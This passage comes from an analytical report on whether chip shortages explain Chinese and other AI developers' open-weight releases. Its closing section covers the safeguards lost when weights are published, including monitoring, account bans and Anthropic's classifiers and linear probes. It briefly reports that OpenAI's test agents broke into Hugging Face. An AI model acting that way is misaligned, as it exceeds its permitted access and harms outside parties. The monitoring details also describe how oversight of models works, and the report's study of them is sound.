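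Part of the transcript, translated by Momentum Works (2026), suggests that DeepSeek loses little when it publishes a model and outside hosts take some of its customers, however many chips it has. Liang said the first goal for its models was "not that everyone finds them useful, but that we find them useful", because a model that speeds up DeepSeek's research helps it build the next one sooner. He also expected competition to keep every developer's profits modest. This could change if DeepSeek came to depend on API sales. Liang said the company could put all its effort into selling API access if technical progress stopped.

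When DeepSeek (2026) released the finished version of V4-Pro in August, it introduced separate peak and off-peak prices, effective 16 August, with off-peak rates half as high. DeepSeek said this would let customers schedule their work more flexibly, and it did not mention a shortage. Even so, such pricing makes most sense for a company whose chips are fully used at busy times and partly idle at others.

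This complicates the economic argument for publication, which assumes that the developer's chips are always fully used. If they are fully used only at peak hours, outside hosts can also take off-peak sales that the developer could have made itself. The shortage then reduces the cost of publishing by less.

DeepSeek has also helped outside hosts directly. On 20 October it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its own large-scale service. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) that the company wanted AGI to come sooner. That motive is different from wanting other companies to serve its models, which would also be a good reason to publish the software.

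### Zhipu's rationing and expansion

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is the most useful of the three cases because it began 2026 by rationing its service and had greatly expanded it by August. Its Coding Plan is a subscription for people who use its GLM models to write software. In January, Zhipu cut sales of the plan to 20 percent of their earlier level, according to Caixin. It raised prices in February and March and gave refunds to Coding Plan customers on 13 April.

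Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5 on 11 February, during this rationing. It used the MIT licence, so hosts could sell access to the model without paying Zhipu. Zhipu also raised the price of the Coding Plan by 30 percent that week, according to *GLM-5* (2026), a review on Hugging Face. The shortage came before publication, as the economic argument requires. But Zhipu had probably decided to release its models openly before the shortage, since its product manager, Li Zixuan, attributed that decision to the success of DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025.

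Zhipu was able to raise its prices even though its model weights were free. Its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, while the number of tokens on its platform grew more than fortyfold, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Huxiu reports that a Chinese research institute found a similar rise in the average price of model services across the country, from 6.8 yuan in late 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Part of that rise may reflect changes in which models people bought. When outside hosts are also short of chips, publishing a model's weights may do little to reduce the developer's margin.

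Zhipu's revenue from its API and subscriptions grew from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million in the first half of 2026. Publishing its models did not prevent this growth, but nobody knows how much Zhipu would have earned with closed models.

By the end of August, Zhipu was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and had opened the Coding Plan to all users. Two trials give a rough idea of the expansion. Before launching GLM-5 in February, Zhipu offered it free under another name on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where it processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day. Zhipu later tested a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also anonymously, on OpenRouter and a second platform, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, about 250 times as many per day. The number of chips must have grown much less, because the newer model uses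 fewer than half as many weights per token and ran on more efficient software. Limited interest, rather than limited capacity, may also have held down use in February.

Zhipu also told investors that its cost per token had fallen by 80 percent since the start of the year. But its gross margin on API services was only 24.6 percent in the first half, about six percentage points higher than in 2025. If costs had fallen that far across the whole business while prices doubled, the margin should have risen much more. The savings probably came late in the period or applied to only part of its traffic.

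### GLM-5.3 as a test

The economic argument predicts that a developer will publish less, or later, as it obtains more chips. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, when it was no longer limiting sales of the Coding Plan. At first only Coding Plan subscribers could use the model, but the company already planned to publish the weights, SiliconANGLE reported. Zhipu chose to wait until after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners to publish them, because of concern about the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

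Zhipu therefore published its best model even after a large increase in capacity, which is evidence against the idea that it published only because it lacked chips. The evidence would be stronger if Zhipu had gained plenty of spare capacity, but demand had grown too. Zhipu was still charging high prices and telling investors about "persistent global supply constraints" on compute. The economic argument depends on capacity relative to demand, so a company with ten times as many chips and ten times as much demand is as short of compute as before.

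The two-week delay fits the prediction better, though security is the more likely reason for it. Zhipu had published GLM-5's weights at launch, and SemiAnalysis dates the publication of GLM-5.2's weights to 16 June, when that model launched. With GLM-5.3, Zhipu planned a period in which no outside host could compete with its own service. But it also restricted its models' most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities to verified researchers and institutions, and a company mainly interested in filling its new chips would probably have kept the weights private for longer than two weeks.

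Zhipu told investors that it publishes open models because it needs their wide distribution to learn how they perform on real tasks. This resembles Habibi's model, in which outside use improves the developer's next model. But Zhipu does not automatically see how its models are used on other companies' computers, so it has to learn from users' reports, or from people who discover an open model and then become customers of Zhipu's own service. In the second case, more chips would make openness more valuable, because Zhipu could serve more of the customers that its open models attract.

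### What the order of events can show

For each model, the table compares the signs of a shortage with the developer's earlier commitments to openness.

| Model | Signs of capacity | Commitment to openness | Publication of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Sales cut to 20 percent in January 2026 | Followed DeepSeek's success | 11 February 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long outage in March; capacity warning at launch | Policy of publishing all models by January 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
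| Kimi K3 | Restricted access by April; sign-ups paused on 19 July | Kimi K2 published in July 2025; K3 weights promised at launch | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Coding Plan open to all users in August | Weights promised at launch | Planned after two weeks of evaluation |

All three companies published models while short of compute, but each had adopted a policy of openness before the capacity problems of 2026, so those problems cannot have caused the policy. Earlier shortages could have contributed to it, particularly at Moonshot, but that company's refusal of business in 2024 shows that it could be short of chips without publishing its models.

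The changes within each company are more informative than the coincidence. Moonshot went from closed to open models while it remained short of compute. Zhipu obtained many more chips and still planned to publish. Neither company's openness clearly tracked its compute capacity. However, two companies are a small sample, and both had other reasons to change or keep their policies, such as the need to become known and the example of DeepSeek.

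This evidence does not show what the companies would have done with more chips. Even if a shortage was not the original reason for openness, it could help an existing policy survive as a developer gains paying customers, by making publication less costly. It could also affect the terms of publication. Moonshot needed other companies' chips and wanted income from those companies when it asked most hosts of K3 for an agreement, which it had not done with earlier models.

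Public statements cannot settle whether a compute shortage led the companies to publish their models either. The companies cited restraint, feedback and scientific progress to explain their openness, and chips to explain high prices or limits on sales. These explanations may be sincere, but a company seeking investors or customers also has reason not to admit that it gives its best product away because it cannot serve everyone. A capacity forecast written before the decision to publish would be much better evidence.

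DeepSeek could soon provide a stronger test of whether a compute shortage helps keep its models open. Huxiu cites reports that DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Liang told investors that he wants the company to build its own large computing clusters. If DeepSeek gets enough chips to meet demand and then starts to delay or withhold its best weights, contrary to what Liang told investors, the earlier shortage probably helped keep its models open. If it still publishes them on launch day, DeepSeek evidently does so even without a shortage.

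## Comparing developers: does openness follow compute?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu alone cannot show whether a shortage of chips leads developers to publish their models. All three are Chinese start-ups with strong open competitors, and any of these traits could explain their openness. It is more useful to look at developers with more chips and at companies that changed their release policy.

### Compute, rationing and release at ten developers

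Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute for five American developers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and include research and training as well as inference. Epoch AI has not yet made such estimates for Chinese developers. The table combines the estimates with the rationing and releases described in earlier sections.

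| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% range) | Rationing in 2026 | Release of its strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | Daily limits for Plus subscribers | Hosted; also published a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | Cap on Meta's use of Gemini | Hosted; also publishes smaller models |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | Tighter limits at busy hours | Hosted, or limited to chosen customers |
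| Meta | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) | None known | Published Llama; reportedly planned a closed successor |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.6 million (0.55–0.7 million) | None known; SpaceX rented chips to rivals | Hosted |
| Alibaba | Not estimated | Stopped selling its basic coding package | Closed, then open-weight in August 2026, then closed again |
| Moonshot | Not estimated | Paused new subscriptions | Open-weight |
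| DeepSeek | Not estimated | High price for V4-Pro | Open-weight |
| Zhipu | Not estimated | Cut sales of its Coding Plan | Open-weight |
| Mistral | Not estimated | None known | Open-weight |

Whether a developer rations use does not predict whether it publishes its models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limited use in 2026 and kept their best models closed. Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the argument that a compute shortage leads developers to publish weights, because it rationed access and rented chips from competitors but published no weights.

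A large stock of chips doesn't prevent a shortage either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. About half of it went to serving around a billion users, and a few months later the company still had to set new limits.

Total compute separates the two groups better. The American developers with more than half a million H100-equivalents keep their best models closed, or in Meta's case were moving that way, while the Chinese start-ups publish theirs. The gap in compute is probably very wide. By August 2026, Zhipu was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. If each chip matched an H100, that would be about a seventeenth of what OpenAI had eight months earlier.

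Estimates of China's total compute differ. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, well above Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI. It first estimates that running all of China's AI services takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously. If deployed chips are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them for inference, to which the article adds 128,000 for training. It reaches 2.8 million by assuming that only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or not yet installed. A share of one-tenth would raise the total to 5.6 million, and three-tenths would lower it to 1.9 million.

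A colleague independently reached 2.7 million by counting chip shipments, smuggling and foreign rentals, which gives the result some support. But if four-fifths of China's chips really are idle, its developers can be short of compute only because the idle chips belong to other companies or aren't ready to use. The national total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Moonshot or Zhipu could use. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis points out in The Decoder that Chinese companies can also easily rent chips abroad.

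Another weakness of H100-equivalents is that they measure arithmetic speed, while the speed at which a model writes its answers depends mainly on how fast memory delivers data. The specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) show that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision, but its memory is almost as fast. A comparison in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how many users a developer with Huawei chips can serve.

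Total compute could correlate with closed models simply because it reflects money. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together made at least $350 billion in capital investments in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers made less than $40 billion. Bank of America put China's spending higher, at $98 billion. A poor developer can't rent more chips when its servers fill up, as a rich one can, but it is often also little known and has few paying customers to lose, which gives it other reasons to publish.

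### Meta and other well-supplied publishers

Meta's record suggests that a shortage of chips is not the only reason to publish models. Meta published models for years, though it is among the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta and four other American companies together own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, although Meta's AI laboratory uses only part of Meta's share.

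Meta released the first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023 under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Outside hosts could not legally sell access to it, so the release could not have been a way to serve paying customers on other companies' chips. Meta allowed commercial use with LLaMA 2 that July. In remarks quoted by Habibi, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted to build the technology into every Meta product and did not expect much revenue from LLaMA in the near term. Meta had little to lose by giving the model away, and outsiders might improve it.

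Habibi found some evidence that outsiders did respond to LLaMA's release. Habibi compared weekly activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between about 6,400 researchers who worked on language models and about 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method. LLaMA may not have caused all of this increase, because this was a busy period for AI research and the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster before the release.

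In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued for open models in his essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed, though it intended to offer open versions eventually. A lack of chips doesn't explain Meta's original policy or its move away from it.

OpenAI and Google also publish some models, but not the ones that use the most of their chips. In December 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Twenty-two releases from five Chinese developers ranked above it (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). OpenAI loses few sales by publishing such a model, and frees few of the chips that its best models need.

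### Habibi's regression

Habibi also tested statistically which models developers publish. The sample consists of 86 language models from a Stanford University dataset, and all the data predate 2025. Habibi chose models with a score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which random guessing earns about 25 points out of 100. The regression is

*y* = α + β(*Q* − *Q*ₒ) + γ*X* + ε,

where *y* is 1 if the developer published the model and 0 if it did not. *Q* is the model's score, and *Q*ₒ is the score of the best open model available at the time. *X* stands for other characteristics, such as whether the developer is a for-profit company, and ε for everything the equation leaves out.

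Habibi's estimates of β are between −0.010 and −0.011. A model that led the best open one by 10 points was therefore 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open than a model with no lead. Once the equation included the lead, the model's own score made almost no difference, so openness depended on whether customers could get something similar for free.

For-profit developers were 18 points less likely to publish than other organisations with a similar lead. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the three companies that Habibi classes as Big Tech, were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. These three were therefore about as likely to publish as developers not run for profit. If a shortage of chips alone explained publication, they should have been less likely to publish, since few developers had access to more chips. Habibi's explanation is that large companies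 have more products that benefit when outsiders improve a model.

The Big Tech estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 9.4 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 39. That interval may be too narrow, because Habibi treats each model as a separate observation even though one company's releases usually follow a common policy. The group has only three companies, so Meta's enthusiasm for openness in those years could account for much of the effect.

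The regression also does not include compute, so it can show that large companies were not especially closed, but not whether a given company publishes more when its servers are full. All of the models came out before the 2026 shortage, but the relation between a model's lead and publication does not depend on that shortage and gives a definite prediction for later cases.

### Alibaba's reversals

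Alibaba is a good case for testing that prediction because it changed its policy on its strongest models twice in less than four months. Unlike the start-ups, it has its own cloud business and a subsidiary that designs chips. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the Max series, the top of Alibaba's Qwen family, to January 2025. Alibaba kept the Max models closed and published smaller ones.

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba was keeping more of its models closed. Hwang, citing the South China Morning Post, describes three new models that customers could use only through Alibaba's cloud and chatbot site. One was Qwen3.5-Omni, whose predecessor had been open. The newspaper attributed the change to a search for revenue, but Alibaba Cloud said the reason was that the Omni series was relatively unpopular with developers on Hugging Face.

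A lack of compute does not explain this first change well. Alibaba's cloud division was rationing its coding packages in April, and in May its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that nearly all of its server cards were in use, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). If the shortage argument were right, Alibaba should have been letting others host more of its models, but it was letting them host fewer. Revenue explains the change better, particularly if few developers would have used the open version anyway.

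Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in early August and within a week published its weights, which it had never done for a Max model. The timing suggests that competition prompted the decision. Moonshot had just published the weights of Kimi K3, which scored 60 on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and the previous Max model 47. Customers could already get a slightly stronger model from several hosts, so Alibaba had little to gain by keeping its own closed. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) also links the decision to other Chinese companies' success in winning market share with open models.

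The published version of the model is evidence against full servers having contributed to the decision, although they may have. It handles only text and has a shorter context, the amount of input a model can consider at once. Alibaba kept image and video input and the full million-token context for its own service. Long inputs use so much chip time that a company trying to pass work to outside hosts would have wanted them to take those requests. Keeping them makes more sense for a company that wants wide adoption without losing its most valuable customers. Alibaba also required services built on the model to seek a separate licence once their revenue passed $50 million a year, which gave it a way to earn money from large hosts.

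Alibaba went back to withholding its top model's weights when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). The company thus stopped publishing its top model's weights as it went from trailing the best open model to claiming a lead over a strong one. Habibi's regression predicts this change, but one company's choices cannot confirm a statistical pattern, and a lead in coding may not extend to other work.

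A better supply of chips could have produced the same change. Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in the quarter that ended in June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. That is more than twice the quarterly average of its plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. Alibaba also charged $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, down from $2.00 for Qwen3.8-Max, though both have 2.4 trillion weights. The lower price suggests spare capacity, since a company with full servers has little reason to cut prices. However, Alibaba may have been responding to Moonshot's price cuts in October, and more efficient software could also have lowered its costs.

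Safety is another possible motive. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after a series of incidents raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. The company still planned to publish smaller versions soon. That plan would fit both a safety policy aimed at the most capable models and the ordinary commercial practice of publishing weaker models and selling access to the best.

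Competition and revenue explain Alibaba's decisions better than compute does. Revenue was always a reason to close models, but competition outweighed it in August, when a rival was giving away a stronger model. Compute could have contributed in August and November, but in the spring Alibaba did the opposite of what the shortage argument implies.

### Adoption, reputation and distrust of servers

Many observers think Chinese developers release open models because they want them to be widely used. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, publishing gives researchers credibility in the international AI community, and companies hope that people who use an open model will later buy their other products. Alibaba can profit directly from wide use by selling cloud services. When Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its main language model on Qwen3, Meinhardt and colleagues thought the choice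 might bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no comparable cloud business.

A company that publishes to become known should lose interest in publishing once it is well known. Hwang reports that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors on a call that the company no longer needed open models to win recognition abroad. Zhang also said that customers who had planned to run the models on their own servers were gradually moving to Zhipu's API. Yet Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June and promised the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. It must have had other reasons to publish, or have found that recognition fades quickly when competitors release new models every few months.

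Alibaba's record fits this explanation just as poorly. Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Fame could explain why Alibaba felt able to close Qwen4-Max, but Qwen was just as famous in August, when the company published a Max model for the first time.

Another explanation is distrust of Chinese servers, which Zhipu's product manager mentioned. Open weights also let wary customers choose a host that keeps none of their data. Such concerns probably matter more as Chinese developers sell more abroad. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that text models earned little in China and that foreign demand for inference had become the developers' main source of growth.

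Some customers have similar worries about American suppliers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) mentions a US government order, since reversed, that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. That episode gives customers a reason to prefer weights they can keep, wherever the developer is based. But Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max despite foreign distrust of Chinese servers. That distrust also cannot explain why the company's policy changed between August and November, since it can hardly have changed much in that time.

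### State policy and the cost of serving the world

Some analysts see Chinese openness as national strategy. In the account of the Shanghai conference, Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, describes this openness as a long-term commitment by China's leaders that grew out of years of American technology restrictions. Luong describes a state-backed system built around open development and rapid deployment, but doesn't settle whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a lack of chips.

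Official encouragement goes back at least to the national AI plan of 2017, long before most of these companies chose a release policy. Baidu remained one of the strongest defenders of closed models until June 2025, when it published its Ernie 4.5 models and cited DeepSeek's success. Moonshot's first model was closed, as were Alibaba's Max models. A policy that stayed roughly constant cannot explain why companies changed their release policies at different times, though it may have made openness easier for all of them to choose.

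Government support has also been mostly indirect. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mainly created favourable conditions rather than paid developers to publish, and that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help. Luong describes Chinese provinces that offered to halve cloud providers' electricity bills, but a company with a closed model benefits from cheaper electricity just as much.

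Graylin, who spoke to the heads of Chinese laboratories at the conference, concluded that commerce influenced openness more than politics did. The executives reported no government pressure to close their models and called Alibaba's closed releases a business decision. They may not have felt free to describe such pressure to a foreign visitor, and the press reported at the time that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

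Zweifel-Keegan links state policy to the chip shortage, arguing that "Beijing can't afford the compute power necessary to centralize generative AI infrastructure", so it promotes open models and leaves other countries to pay for running them. He makes this claim in an opinion column and gives no figures for it.

The available estimates partly support a link between compute and openness. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that all the inference chips deployed in China, for uses ranging from chatbots to surveillance, amounted to 431,000. A Chinese company would need about twice the inference capacity of the whole country to serve an audience the size of OpenAI's from its own servers, if its models needed as much compute to run. More efficient models would reduce that requirement, but probably not enough for a start-up to meet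 it.

China's largest companies appear able to fund their compute but unable to buy enough advanced chips. ByteDance alone planned to invest up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the ratings agency Moody's and relayed by Crowdfund Insider. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for the same year, though the two sums cover different things. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China, most of them models weakened to comply with US export rules.

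Another problem with the claim is that Moonshot and Alibaba, rather than Beijing, decide how to release their models. Each company's choice depends more on its own customers and chips than on whether China could serve users worldwide. A national shortage might make officials favour open models more without being the reason any particular company publishes.

### Shared research costs and pressure on competitors

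Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, offers an explanation based on a shortage of research compute rather than inference compute. Lambert cites two recent studies, by the research institute Ai2 and by Epoch AI, which estimate that about 80 percent of the compute behind a leading model goes to research and development and the rest to the final training run. When Chinese developers publish detailed technical reports along with their models, competitors can skip experiments that others have already run, so each developer needs fewer chips to keep up.

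This is a good reason for Chinese developers to want an open industry, but a weaker reason for any one of them to publish, because a company can read its competitors' reports and keep its own work secret. American developers with closed models can read the reports too, although Lambert thinks they learn less because they are some months ahead. Companies will therefore keep sharing only if they expect others to do the same or gain something else from publishing. They can also describe a successful method in a technical report without releasing the weights.

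The savings may be smaller than Lambert's argument implies. Epoch AI studied the research spending that MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed before going public. A developer that can learn from others should need fewer experiments and put more of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, but Zhipu did not, and at all three companies these runs took less than half the total. Epoch AI acknowledges that three companies are too few to measure how much shared knowledge saves.

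A developer may also publish to hurt its competitors. Lv notes that capable open models make it harder for closed developers to keep their prices high. Alibaba charged about $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. A company with few chips cannot push prices down much by hosting its model itself, because it soon has to turn customers away. If it publishes the model, many hosts can offer it at a lower price at once. The shortage thus makes publishing a more useful way to compete, even if the shortage isn't the original reason to publish.

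The evidence that publication itself hurts rivals is mixed. On 17 July, just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, shares in SoftBank, which many investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell by 9 percent, according to Fortune. Shares in Zhipu, which publishes its own models, fell by almost 30 percent. Investors may already have taken Moonshot's promise to publish into account, but the weights were still ten days away, and a strong, cheap model would have worried them even if it had been closed. Zhipu's larger fall suggests that open models can do the most damage to other open developers.

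### Few companies and shared circumstances

The comparison is strongest as evidence against simple versions of the shortage argument. Meta published its best models although it had plenty of chips, and Anthropic rationed its service without publishing any models. A shortage is therefore neither necessary for publication nor enough to cause it. The compute estimates are imprecise (Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents), but these conclusions do not depend on exact figures.

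It is much harder to tell whether a shortage makes publication more likely. The ten developers did not decide independently. Baidu and Zhipu followed DeepSeek, and Alibaba responded to other Chinese companies, so DeepSeek's success in early 2025 may account for much of the pattern. The Chinese developers also have limited access to advanced chips, their foreign customers distrust their servers, and their domestic customers pay little for text models. Because these conditions nearly always occur together, a larger sample of Chinese companies would do little to show which condition matters most.

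Developers outside both China and the United States could help show whether openness follows compute. Mistral, a French company that Epoch AI describes as relatively poor in compute, published Mistral Large 3. It and gpt-oss-120b were the only non-Chinese models among the 25 top-ranked open models in December 2025. Neither Chinese policy nor distrust of Chinese servers can explain Mistral's decision, which gives some support to the idea that developers with little compute are more willing to publish. But a developer with few chips may still have enough to serve its customers, and Mistral could have published simply to become better known. Cohere, though smaller than OpenAI or Google, kept most of its models closed in the years that Habibi studied.

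## What is lost when anyone can run the model

Whatever the reason for publishing a model's weights, the developer can no longer apply monitoring, classifiers, rate limits or account-level enforcement to copies it does not run. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer also loses the power to update safeguards or discontinue the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Zhipu, add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot trace misuse back to its source.

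A third-party host can still choose to apply most of these controls to the copies it runs, but only the user can apply them to a self-hosted copy.

| Control | What it requires | Copy on a third-party host | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Records of requests and answers, linked to customers | The host can keep records; the developer sees only what the host shares | Only the user has records |
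| Classifiers | A position between the user and the model, and chips to run them | The host can add them at its own expense | Only if the user installs them |
| Rate limits | A count of each customer's requests | The host sets its own | The user's hardware is the only limit |
| Account-level enforcement | A way to recognise a customer | The host can ban a customer, who can go to another host | There is no account to ban |
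| Updating safeguards | Control of the running copy | The host can install an update or ignore it | The user can ignore it |
| Withdrawal | Control of every copy | One host can stop; others can continue | Impossible |

### Monitoring use and banning accounts

Monitoring can reveal much more about an operation than its public results do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Readers of the posts could see only the personas, but OpenAI could also see that the accounts had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms and for help with work reports that discussed the operation's security. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia. OpenAI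 banned the network, which used an automated chatbot alongside prompts typed by hand.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the second half it banned 1.45 million, and 1,700 of 52,000 appeals succeeded. The totals are a poor measure of serious misuse, because Anthropic also bans people for lesser breaches, such as using Claude from a country it does not serve.

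A company has to know who its customers are to ban a person and not just an account. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for some uses of Claude, according to a saved copy of its help page, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Without such checks, banned users can return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. OpenAI was finding a growing number of groups that appeared to use several models. When a group does this, each developer sees only part of its activity.

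Developers also miss some attacks, or find them late. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. But an outside firm, Gambit Security, revealed that one person had used two AI services to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks, after recovering the attacker's own materials, according to ai-era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*.

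In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had the records it needed to work this out but had not yet connected them with the attack.

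Third-party hosts can keep records and ban customers too, but a ban by one host does not bind the others. Seven hosts offered Kimi K3 on its first day, so someone banned by one could have tried the other six. Even a developer of closed models may not apply every check wherever its models run. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material, but its *Transparency Hub* describes this only for Anthropic's own services.

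### Classifiers and their compute costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built for Claude. The researchers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate example conversations from the rules, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer after every token and could stop it partway through. In automated tests, the classifiers raised the share of attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons that Claude refused from 14 percent to more than 95 percent.

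The classifiers increased the compute needed for inference by 23.7 percent. They also blocked some harmless requests, raising refusals on Anthropic's consumer service by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic's next system used much less compute, although the first change increased it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. This caught more attacks but used about 50 percent more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute and passed on roughly 10 percent of conversations. Together, the pair uses about 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to check everything with the large classifier. Combined with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4.

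The remaining savings came mostly from linear probes. While a model writes, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations. A probe uses them to estimate the probability that a conversation is harmful:

*p* = σ(*W*·ψ + *b*).

Here ψ is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. In the final system, a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a classifier.

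This system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier, and Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1 percent. These figures are consistent, since 23.7 percent increased by half is about 36 percent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 percent. It flagged only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that extracted full answers to all eight forbidden questions.

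Probes need far less compute than a separate monitor, but only for someone who runs the model and so already has its activations. According to *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a separate monitor with *P* weights needs about 2*PL* calculations to read *L* tokens. A probe that averages the activations needs about *LH* + 2*H*, where *H* is the number of activations per token. With 8 billion weights, 1,000 tokens and 5,000 activations per token, the monitor needs about 16 trillion calculations and the probe about 5 million. Anyone who has only the text must first run it through a large model to get activations, which removes most of the saving.

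A third-party host runs the model, so it could use probes. Unless the developer supplied the probes, the host would need staff to train and test them for each model it offers. A host with few engineers is more likely to add a ready-made text monitor, which takes less work to set up but needs more chips to run.

A shortage of chips makes any of these checks more expensive. In the earlier invented example, a company can serve 3 trillion tokens a day at a margin of $1 per million and has more customers than it can serve. If classifiers add 23.7 percent to the compute for each answer, it can serve only 2.43 trillion tokens and loses about $570,000 a day. If they add 1 percent, it loses about $30,000. A company with enough idle chips would lose no sales in either case and would pay only to run those chips.

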